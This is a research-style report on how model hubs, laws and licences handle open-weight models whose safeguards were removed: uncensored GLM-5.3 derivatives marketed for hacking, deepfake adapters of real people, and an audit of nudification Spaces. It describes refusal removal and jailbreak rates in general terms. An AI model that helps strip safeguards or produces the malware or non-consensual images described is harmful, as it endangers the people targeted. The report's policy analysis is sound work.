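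Within about six weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, an uploader had published a derivative with the refusals removed and marketed it explicitly for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face took the model down in early October. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered other models advertised as unrestricted, including another GLM-5.3 derivative. That derivative was gated, and its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts also still offered models marketed for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

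The company may act only on models that people report, and it may not have received reports about the rest. Or it may have judged the gate on the second derivative model sufficient. Both explanations fit what happened, so an uploader who wanted to follow the rules could not tell from the removal which was right.

Anthropic found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's original refusals at least 64% of the time. A safety patch that perfectly restored those refusals would therefore stop some careless or impulsive users but make little difference to a determined attacker.

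### What "designed" could mean

The policy bans content "designed" to gain unauthorised access, but Stokel-Walker points out that someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for that purpose. Hugging Face could judge what a model is designed for by how its maker describes it, what its maker trained it to do, or how it behaves.

The October removal looks most like a judgement based on the model's description. Moderators can check descriptions quickly, and a maker who advertises a model for attacks has supplied the evidence. But the uploader could post the same weights under a blander name. A rule that depends on descriptions also discourages honest labels, which warn downloaders what they are getting and which researchers need to count these models. Moderators will also misread some honest labels, because "offensive security" is an ordinary profession in which companies pay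 people to attack their own systems.

Hugging Face has also not consistently removed models on the basis of their descriptions. The makers of one model that was still available in November said that it had generated ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in tests. If their account is true, the model generates malicious code. A separate phrase in the policy, which does not mention design, bans content that "attempts" to do so, although that is an odd word for a model that generates code only when prompted.

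Judging by training would produce the stranger result that Z.ai's own release is a better candidate for removal than the derivative, unless the derivative's maker also trained it on attacks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and someone who later removed the refusals did not necessarily add any hacking skill.

Behaviour is closer to what makes a model dangerous, but compliance alone is a crude measure. A small story-writing model might comply with every request for an exploit and never produce one that works, while the original GLM-5.3 can produce a working exploit with only a little persuasion. A sensible test would combine a model's capability with how readily it complies. Hugging Face could then treat a derivative of GLM-5.3 more strictly than a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, whatever their makers called them. The discretionary clause already allows this, but the company would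 have to pay for testing, and uploaders could follow the rule only if it published the threshold.

### Whether a hub should host uncensored models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used tool for removing refusals, rejects the idea that an unrestricted model is designed for anything in particular. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker. He regards safety training as censorship and compares AI to a search engine, which criminals also use. He also objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR, in the story carried by WYSU, that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever".

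Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Stokel-Walker's article. There is little evidence that research accounts for most of it. The applications that Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs found include many general chatbots and role-play services, which are usually legal and often harmless, but few of them are research.

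The best evidence for hosting models with weakened safeguards comes from security work, some of it at Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems using tens of thousands of automated actions. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but Boudier (2026) recalls in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that this failed because the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the safeguards on American models had hampered the defence and that the company used a Chinese open model instead. A defender in that position needs a model that will read malicious code without refusing and that can run privately, so that sensitive records stay on the defender's own systems, but this does not show that the defender needs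 a model that will also help plan a bombing.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks someone needs to talk to Hugging Face about hosting them. He concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees offering finished models to everyone as a different matter. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits do not outweigh the risks and that developers lose control of a model once they release it. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called the models "certainly problematic" and said that frontier capability is now available to anyone, "with no guardrails".

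Kurtz exaggerates a little, and his company sells protection against such attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The study covered GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. A lag of several months gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws using better models.

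Much of the disagreement is about how much a hub adds to what people could do anyway. For a small model it adds little, because automated tools can remove the refusals in minutes on a cheap laptop. But GLM-5.3's weights take up about 640 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so modifying it requires expensive hardware, and a finished derivative, especially a compressed one, saves a would-be attacker money and effort. Woodward's distinction is therefore strongest for the largest and most capable models, where removing a few uploads could also make a difference, at least until someone posts another copy.

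Andrew Arditi's research helped make it possible to remove a model's safeguards. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker. Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that their developers control entirely and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could customise a model without removing every safeguard, 何 reports. A security team could then have a model that analyses malware but still declines to help with a biological weapon. Such models would weaken the argument for hosting unrestricted ones, since people with a legitimate need would have an alternative. They would not satisfy Weidmann, who objects to having the restrictions chosen for him.

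### Ollama, GitHub and ModelScope

An uploader who moved to another platform would not necessarily face stricter rules. GitHub prohibits using its site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, but since 2021 it has expressly allowed security tools and exploits that have both good and bad uses. GitHub's rule is more permissive than a ban on anything "designed" for unauthorised access, because it requires a connection with an actual attack. WYSU notes that people can download the tools for removing refusals from GitHub.

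Ollama's registry distributes a popular family of uncensored models, so in practice the company does not exclude a model for lacking refusals. Alibaba's ModelScope operates under Chinese law, which requires online platforms to stop the spread of prohibited information when they find it. Some political content is prohibited, so a derivative like R1-1776 might be less acceptable there than on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues nevertheless found uncensored models on Chinese hubs.

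### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As far as public reports show, the purchase had not closed by early December. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. Until the purchase closes, Hugging Face remains a separate company and is responsible for its own policy.

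In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. The announcement does not mention the content policy, uncensored models or who will decide on removals.

If Nvidia completes the purchase, it would control Hugging Face and could have the hub ban uncensored models or expressly permit them. The terms allow such changes to take effect ten days after the hub posts them. Nvidia could also pay for the testing that a capability-based rule would need. The purchase alone would not change the contract with uploaders, which names Hugging Face, Inc. as the other party, and a parent company is not usually liable for a subsidiary's obligations merely because it owns it.

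Nvidia would have its own interests in those decisions. It is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models, and it sells the processors that many people use to modify and run them. For derivatives of its own models, Nvidia would be both the original developer, with the expertise to make a more robust version, and the owner of the site, with the power to remove weakened derivatives. Hugging Face already has both roles for models its staff made, such as Zephyr.

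## Image models of real people: banned on Civitai, re-uploaded to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai, a model hub that specialises in image generation, banned models made to imitate real people. Its users had already begun copying these models, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since removed some, including several that journalists reported to it. Most relevant laws cover the images people make with such models but do not clearly cover the models themselves, so a hub often has no legal duty to delete the models.

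Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* explains that many of these models are adapters that let an image generator draw a particular person. Most of the adapters Transformer reviewed were meant for generators built to make pornography. Such adapters have no refusals to restore. Downloaders can leave out the usual safeguard, a filter on the finished picture, so in practice safeguards depend on the hubs that distribute the files and the online services that run them.

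### Civitai's ban and the archive

Before the ban, Civitai was the main source of image models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 of them on Civitai and Hugging Face, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women.

According to 404 Media, the pressure on Civitai came from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with sexual images made without consent. Civitai's cloud provider, OctoML, had put similar pressure on the site after an earlier 404 Media investigation, first adding a filter against sexually explicit images and then ending the relationship. Civitai looked for another provider and told its users to complain to OctoML. Payment processors are probably harder to replace, which may explain why Civitai gave way in 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, an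 American law against publishing intimate images without consent, passed that May and may also have contributed.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that it deleted at least 50,000. By then, users had organised an archive on Discord, and some were sharing software that uploaded models to Hugging Face in batches. The re-uploads had names such as "Test model", so neither visitors nor moderators could tell from a model's page whom it imitated.

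The 5,000 re-uploaded models that 404 Media reported in July 2025 were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The share may have grown since then, because uploads were continuing and hundreds of people were still in the Discord channel. Civitai's ban therefore moved some models to Hugging Face, where they were harder to come across by accident. 404 Media did not report how often people downloaded the new copies, so the ban's effect on use is unknown.

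A hub can easily recognise exact copies of deleted models. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents, and the Zurich researchers' list includes the hashes of the deleted models. Hugging Face could compute the same hash for every upload and hold any match for a person to review. Review would be necessary because not every model of a real person is for pornography. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. The check would stop bulk copying but not someone willing to alter each file, because even a slight change gives a file a different hash.

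### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media pointed out that it does not expressly ban models of real people. A moderator might reasonably hesitate over an adapter that has a blank description and can also produce ordinary portraits. Transformer found files whose purpose was much clearer. Dozens had names that identified them as being for pornographic images of particular celebrities. One file, for sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress, had been on the hub for almost five months.

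Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed some of them but left up others, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. The main uploaders still had their accounts. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it. She did not say whether the company was searching for these models itself.

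Eleven months later, the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, and some uploaders had lost some or all of their files. But most of the uploaders' accounts still seemed to exist, and Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described many similar models still on the site. One user offered more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face did not respond before the article was published.

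Hugging Face has applied a stricter standard at least once. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, it took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing while leaving up equivalent models of Joe Biden. A co-founder attributed one removal partly to the company's terms, which prohibit impersonation without consent. If that is the rule, nearly all the Civitai re-uploads break it, whether or not anyone uses them for pornography.

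### The AI Forensics audit

Visitors to Hugging Face can also use image models in a web browser, without downloading them, through applications called Spaces. Users build the Spaces, but many run on Hugging Face's own computers. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, checked these applications for safeguards in three ways. It did not examine the downloadable models from Civitai.

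AI Forensics began by collecting, on 25 June 2026, up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. It had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded photograph. A US senator's letter about the audit gives the number of Spaces as nearly 500, so about 15 had a filter. Reading the code could miss a filter that runs elsewhere, for example at an outside company that supplies the model. AI Forensics also acknowledges that the language model may have misclassified some Spaces.

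Missing filters matter because seven of nine underlying models tested complied with a request to undress someone. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave the same plain request to the models behind the first nine image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking, using an AI-generated photograph so that no real person was involved. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Nine models are too few to give a rate for the whole hub, but these are among the first that a visitor would see.

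To learn what people ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which had nothing to suggest a sexual purpose and gave every user an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the researchers logged 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A Google language model classed 73% of them, or about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Another 3.6% of all the requests concerned recognisable public figures. About 53 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, targeted a minor.

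The researchers checked a sample of these classifications by hand but did not publish an error rate. The share could be lower on image-editing Spaces in general, although the researchers call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. People whom Gemini has turned away may be especially likely to try an unfamiliar Space, and someone who gets an error may reword the request and send it again. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. They also could not tell how many photographs showed real people. Even if the true share were half as large, these requests would be common on a service with almost no filters.

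### Replies and referrals

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publication. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Hassan repeated both statements in a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked Hugging Face to explain the technical limits and the part that the hub, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside provider each play in preventing misuse. She asked for a reply by 20 August, though a letter from one senator does not compel one.

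Hugging Face has a reasonable point about the whole platform, which has 1.5 million Spaces written by different people, some of which send requests to outside services. But it could reduce the harm without inspecting every request. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype the organisation built to test Spaces automatically and identify those able to produce such images. Hugging Face could use a similar tool to find unfiltered Spaces and require their owners to add a filter. Owners would not need to retrain anything, because Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, comes with a checker that flags explicit images. The few Spaces with a filter mostly used that checker.

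In France, the High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit to the European Commission, the police service that takes reports of illegal content, and the media regulator, Arcom. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported the referral two days after the audit came out. A referral does not establish that anyone broke the law, and AI Forensics drew no legal conclusions.

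### Which laws reach a model file

A law against intimate images made without consent does not automatically cover an adapter that can produce them. The adapter file contains no visible picture of anyone, and it can produce one only when someone uses it with an image generator and a prompt. The main laws treat these adapters differently.

| Law | What it requires or prohibits | Does it reach a model file? | Status in early December 2026 |
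|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts must act on illegal content once they know of it | Only if another law makes the file illegal | In force |
| EU ban on nudification systems | No systems made for such images or without reasonable safeguards against them | Probably a working Space, less clearly an adapter | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| US Section 230 | Protects hosts from most civil claims over users' uploads | Probably protects the host of one | In force |
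| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | No | Removal duty in force since May 2026 |
| UK offence on image generators | No making, possessing or supplying of tools made for child sexual abuse images | Yes | Passed by Parliament |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's uploads can be held liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Hosts must give the public a way to report illegal content, and a report counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload. It sets further duties on transparency and reducing risks, the heaviest of which apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (White &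 Case, 2026).

The Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and the laws of member states, which mostly concern images. For example, a 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexually explicit fakes of people. A report of such a fake on a model's page could therefore oblige the hub to remove the picture but leave it unclear whether the adapter is also illegal. The Act does require platforms to apply their own terms diligently and objectively, which gives a regulator a reason to ask why Hugging Face left up files that plainly broke its policy.

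The EU's new ban on nudification systems goes further. Legislators agreed on it on 7 May 2026 as part of a package of changes to the AI Act (Euronews, 2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as covering AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. The second part comes unusually close to a legal duty to restore a missing safeguard. A popular Space that undresses people on request and has no filter seems to fall under the ban, and the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to banned practices.

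Stan argues that the ban will fail to address the problem because the tools are on Hugging Face and need not be apps. This objection is stronger for adapters than for Spaces, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from a system (a model plus the software that makes it usable), and an adapter is not even a complete model. It is also unclear whether the duty would fall only on a Space's author or also on the hub whose computers run it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million, according to CaraComp's *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026), so regulators have had almost no time to settle these questions.

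American law gives hubs more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material someone else supplied. A woman who sued Hugging Face for storing an adapter that generates images of her would probably lose, unless she persuaded the court that her claim concerned something other than publishing, such as a defective product. The protection does not cover federal crimes or material the company helped to create. An image generated in a Space is a harder case than a stored file, because Hugging Face may have supplied the computing that produced it. American courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to generated content.

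The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and try to find identical copies. This requirement could cover a sample picture on a model's page, but not the model itself. Authorities have begun to use the Act against websites that show the images. In June 2026, American, French and Italian authorities seized two websites that held thousands of fake nudes of famous women, according to the OECD's *US and International Authorities Seize Deepfake Porn Sites Targeting Famous Women* (2026).

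Britain's Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes electronic files, so it can cover an adapter before anyone has used it. It probably would not cover a general image generator that someone could misuse, because the generator's makers built it for other purposes. A hub that knew it was storing a prohibited adapter and kept distributing it would risk prosecution. Parliament also passed a wider ban on distributing nudification tools, which would cover tools that target adults, but Transformer reported in June 2026 that the ban was not yet in force.

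A similar offence would face more difficulty in the United States. *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court recently treated possession of AI-generated abuse images as protected speech when no real child appears in them. The judges called on the Supreme Court to re-examine that position. If some of these images are lawful to possess, prosecutors would find it harder to defend banning a model merely because it can produce them. The ruling does not help someone whose model imitates a real child.

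### When hubs act

Hubs have acted fastest when a regulator or business partner named the content it wanted removed. Civitai deleted its models of real people within weeks of the demand from payment processors. Hugging Face rewrote its terms after the Australian regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about child abuse material. In September 2025, eSafety also issued an official warning to the company behind three nudification websites, which received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. By late November the company had withdrawn them from Australia. Hugging Face has been slower to enforce its own, broader rule against sexual content made without consent. Models that plainly broke it were still on the hub almost a year after journalists first reported them.

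These cases are few and involve different kinds of action. Changing a contract takes less work than finding thousands of disguised files, and eSafety's account does not give the number of models Hugging Face removed under its new terms. Precise reports also seem to matter, since Hugging Face removed some models within days of receiving the links from Transformer, without any new law or payment rule.

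Payment companies may also have less influence over Hugging Face than over Civitai, because they could not easily object to the whole site because of a small part of it. But their influence on Civitai could still matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a few models whose variants circulate largely through a small number of hubs, including Civitai. If those hubs adopted the same rule at about the same time, archivists would have fewer large sites to move to.

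A demand that names specific content also tends not to cover other content. Hugging Face's new duty for uploaders, which eSafety (2026) lists among its results, covers only child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. An uploader whose adapter makes fake nudes of adult women has no equivalent duty to prevent misuse, although most of the sexual requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded targeted adult women.

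## What model licences require of people who publish modified versions

The original developer's licence, which permits people to copy and change the weights, sets conditions on modified models in addition to the hub's rules. None of the main licences requires anyone to restore safeguards that a modified model has lost. Recent Llama licences ban deliberate removal of safeguards, and some early "responsible AI" licences contain a request for users to keep up with new versions, which might include repaired ones. Google and Meta have since released models under permissive terms with neither provision. No developer is publicly known to have enforced a licence against the maker of an uncensored model.

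### Llama's ban on removing safety measures

Meta's Llama licences incorporate an acceptable-use policy. Such policies have much the same aim as refusal training. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers say they reward preferred answers during training partly to make the model less likely to produce content their policies forbid.

Meta did not at first forbid people to remove its models' safeguards. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* ban using the models for terrorism, malware, fraud and much else, or allowing others to, but neither mentions removing safeguards. The *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, from September 2024, added a ban on doing so. It forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or to switch on functions that Meta has disabled. The *Llama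 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has the same wording. For Chameleon, a research model, Meta uses a nearly identical ban without the word "intentionally".

That word excludes accidental erosion of safeguards, so if Larch were a Llama model, Mira would not have broken the ban by fine-tuning it on furniture-shop conversations. All four Llama policies also require developers to tell end users about "known dangers" of an AI system, but Mira doesn't know about this one. If she found out, she would have to warn users but not repair the model.

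Deliberately removing safeguards looks like a plain breach of Meta's policy. A modifier could argue that the ban covers only removal for an unlawful purpose, because it is one item in a list of ways to "violate the law or others' rights" and removing refusals is rarely illegal in itself. Meta would probably reply that the list defines what counts as a violation. The ban also has no exception for research, so read literally, it prohibits a scientist from removing Llama 4's refusals to study how easily they break. It also covers re-enabling anything Meta chose to disable, whatever Meta's reason. If DeepSeek had released R1 on these terms, Perplexity would have broken them by publishing R1-1776.

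Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) require anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, including redistributors, to supply a copy of the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the derivative's name with "Llama". Meta's acceptable use policy forbids removing safeguards, and it also forbids "facilitating" their removal or the use of disabled functions. Someone who compresses an uncensored Llama and redistributes it hasn't removed any safeguards, but distributing the model arguably counts as facilitating.

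If someone breaks the Llama agreement, Meta may end it, and that person must then delete the Llama materials and stop using them. Even successful enforcement would therefore not restore a model's safeguards. An adapter might not have to be deleted, because the agreement makes modifiers the owners of their own changes, as between them and Meta, and an adapter need not contain any of Meta's weights.

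### Gemma before and after April 2026

Google used to set similar conditions for its Gemma models. Its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". It is unclear whether this covers changes to the weights, because refusal training is not a filter in the usual sense. But the same item also bans intentionally driving Gemma to act against the policy, which probably covers training it to write malware on request.

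Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are stricter than Meta's about downstream use. People who publish a derivative must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement covering it, which makes them responsible for binding the next user. If Google ends someone's licence, that person must delete all their copies of the original model and its derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how it could do so once the weights are on someone else's computer.

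The first version of these terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest Gemma. In his blog post *Gemma*, Willison (2024) disliked the clause because one of the main benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. The current terms, last modified on 1 April 2026, state only that Google may update Gemma from time to time.

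Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google says this gives developers the clarity to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Removing Gemma 4's refusals therefore doesn't break its licence. Earlier models stay under the old terms, so the same edit to Gemma 3 is probably a breach. People had already made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models when Gemma 4 was released.

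In August, Meta also released its new 30-billion-parameter open-weight model under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

### OpenRAIL and the duty to use the latest version

Open and responsible AI licences (OpenRAIL) let people use and change a model free of charge but ban certain uses. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, wrote a general-use version that bans 13 kinds of use, including exploiting minors, impersonating people without consent and giving medical advice. It explicitly allows fine-tuning and has no rule against removing safeguards. An uncensored derivative therefore complies with the licence until someone uses it for a banned purpose.

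BigCode, the project behind the programming model StarCoder, added a ban on generating malware to its own version of the licence. It gives the example of someone who breaches the ban by fine-tuning a BigCode model on known malicious code so that it can produce malware automatically. The licence does not prohibit removing a model's safeguards against producing malware.

The restrictions apply to every derivative of the model. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, compares this to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that modified versions must keep the original terms. As with the older Gemma terms, anyone who supplies a modified version to others must make the restrictions binding on them. BigCode allows different wording if it achieves the same purpose.

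BigCode's licence also requires a derivative to have documentation "of the same or better quality". A fine-tune's model card must cover the same topics as StarCoder's, just as accurately, and describe the changes. If a developer used this licence for a model whose card reported how often it refuses dangerous requests, anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to measure that rate again. This requirement would reveal accidental weakening of safeguards better than any other term in these licences, but only if the original card included such a test.

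BigScience's licence comes closest to imposing a duty to accept repairs, requiring users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience intended users to move to a fixed version after a critical failure with unforeseen harm. But users could read the clause as forcing them to adopt every update at their own expense, even one that made the model worse. Yannic Kilcher, who published GPT-4chan, proposed a version of the licence without the clause, and BigCode also dropped it.

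Where a licence still contains the clause, it would have little effect on derivatives. The licence defines "the Model" separately from derivatives of it, so the duty seems to cover new releases from the original developer but not safety patches from anyone else. Mira would have to fine-tune the new version of Larch herself. That is reasonable if her fine-tune took an afternoon, but perhaps not for a company that spent months on its own. A person who removed the refusals from the old version could also adopt the new one and remove them again.

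Stable Diffusion's original licence has the same clause, and there is little sign that it changed which models people ran. Version 1.5 of the image generator dates from 2022, but a re-uploaded copy was the second most downloaded of all models added to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, according to figures from Longpre and colleagues. People who used it were not necessarily in breach, because the licence doesn't settle whether Stability AI's later generators are new versions of the same model or different models.

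### Apache 2.0, MIT and gpt-oss

Apache 2.0 and MIT are older licences written for ordinary software. Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for most of its Qwen models, while DeepSeek released R1 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under MIT. MIT requires people only to keep the copyright notice and licence text with each copy. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed, so downloaders can see that someone altered the weights, but the licence doesn't require any notice that the model's refusals have been removed.

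OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, a few lines long, in which users agree to obey applicable law. The policy adds little, since the law already applies to them. Users may remove the models' refusals unless a law forbids it.

All of these licences also protect the original developer by supplying the model "as is", without a promise that its safeguards work or that the developer will fix them. Meta's agreement also requires licensees to cover third-party claims against Meta over the licensees' use or distribution of Llama.

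| Licence | May safeguards be removed? | Must restrictions be passed on? | Must updates be taken? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Not expressly banned | Yes, with a copy of the licence | No | Meta |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | Not intentionally | Yes, with a copy of the licence | No | Meta |
| Gemma before version 4 | Probably not | Yes, as a binding term | Not under the current terms | Google, and modifiers against the people they supply |
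| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Yes, but some uses are banned | Yes, as a binding term | Reasonable efforts | The licensor, and modifiers against the people they supply |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Yes, but some uses are banned | Yes, in the same or equivalent words | No | The licensor, and modifiers against the people they supply |
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, most Qwen models) and MIT (R1, GLM-5.3) | Yes | There are none on use | No | The copyright holder, over notices and licence text |
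| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0 and a usage policy) | Yes, if lawful | Not under Apache 2.0 | No | OpenAI |

The last column leaves out people harmed by a derivative. A licence is an arrangement between a developer and its users, so the pupil injured after using the homework app ordinarily could not sue under Larch's licence, even if someone upstream had clearly broken it.

### How restrictions get lost

Licences with an acceptable-use policy cover a small share of model downloads. Longpre and colleagues had annotators record the licences of 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads. Models with such a policy received 14.5% of the sample's downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Models with no documented licence received 31.2% in 2025. Models with open-use licences received more than half of downloads.

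The paper's discussion describes licences with use conditions as becoming more common, but these figures contradict that. The description may refer to gated models, which did become more common. The data end in August 2025, before Google released Gemma 4 and Meta released Muse Glimmer, both under Apache 2.0, so the share with a use policy may have fallen further.

Users find more restrictive licences a nuisance, which gives developers one reason to prefer permissive ones. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 331 Hugging Face discussion threads about general language models by topic. Access and licensing made up 28.3% of the topics raised, more than deployment or fine-tuning, and users had particular trouble getting access to Llama models.

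Restrictions also disappear as models move from one person to the next. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from Hugging Face into 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer had dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence. Some developers may have meant the licence to cover only their own code, with users fetching the model separately. But anyone who read only the application's licence would still think there were no restrictions on use. Laufer and colleagues found a similar shift towards permissive terms between models and their derivatives on Hugging Face.

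### Whether copyright protects the weights

If someone publishes an uncensored version of Llama 4, Meta could claim copyright infringement, breach of contract, or both. Copyright would be the stronger claim because it applies even to people who never agreed to the licence, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

American copyright protects original expression by a human author, and effort alone is not enough. Engineers choose a model's design, training data and training settings, but a program calculates its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued that weights are largely not copyrightable, which leaves it unclear whether there is anything to license.

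A developer could argue that copyright protects a model's weights because choosing and writing the training examples, including those that teach refusals, may involve enough human creativity. A comparison with ordinary software might be weaker. Copyright protects machine code even though computers produce it, but that code translates instructions a programmer wrote, and nobody writes an earlier version of a model's weights. No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights.

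If copyright protects model weights, a ban on removing safeguards should be easier to enforce than a ban on harmful uses. In a 2010 case about the game *World of Warcraft*, the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights. Those rights cover making altered versions, but not uses such as asking a model to write a phishing email. Meta's ban on removing safeguards would therefore have a better legal basis than most of the other items in its policy.

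Meta might be able to have a derivative taken down without winning that argument. American law shields websites from copyright claims over their users' uploads if, among other things, they promptly remove material when the owner complains, so websites tend to comply without investigating. In March 2023, after the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading them, and GitHub disabled the tool. An uploader can dispute such a notice, and the website may then restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. If Meta sued, it would have to defend its copyright in court.

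### Whether a downloader has agreed to anything

A contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it binds only people who accepted it. BigCode calls its licence a contract as well as a copyright licence and requires people to accept it before downloading StarCoder. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's gated page on Hugging Face must also agree to the terms first. If that person then removes the model's refusals, Meta has reasonable evidence of a promise and a breach.

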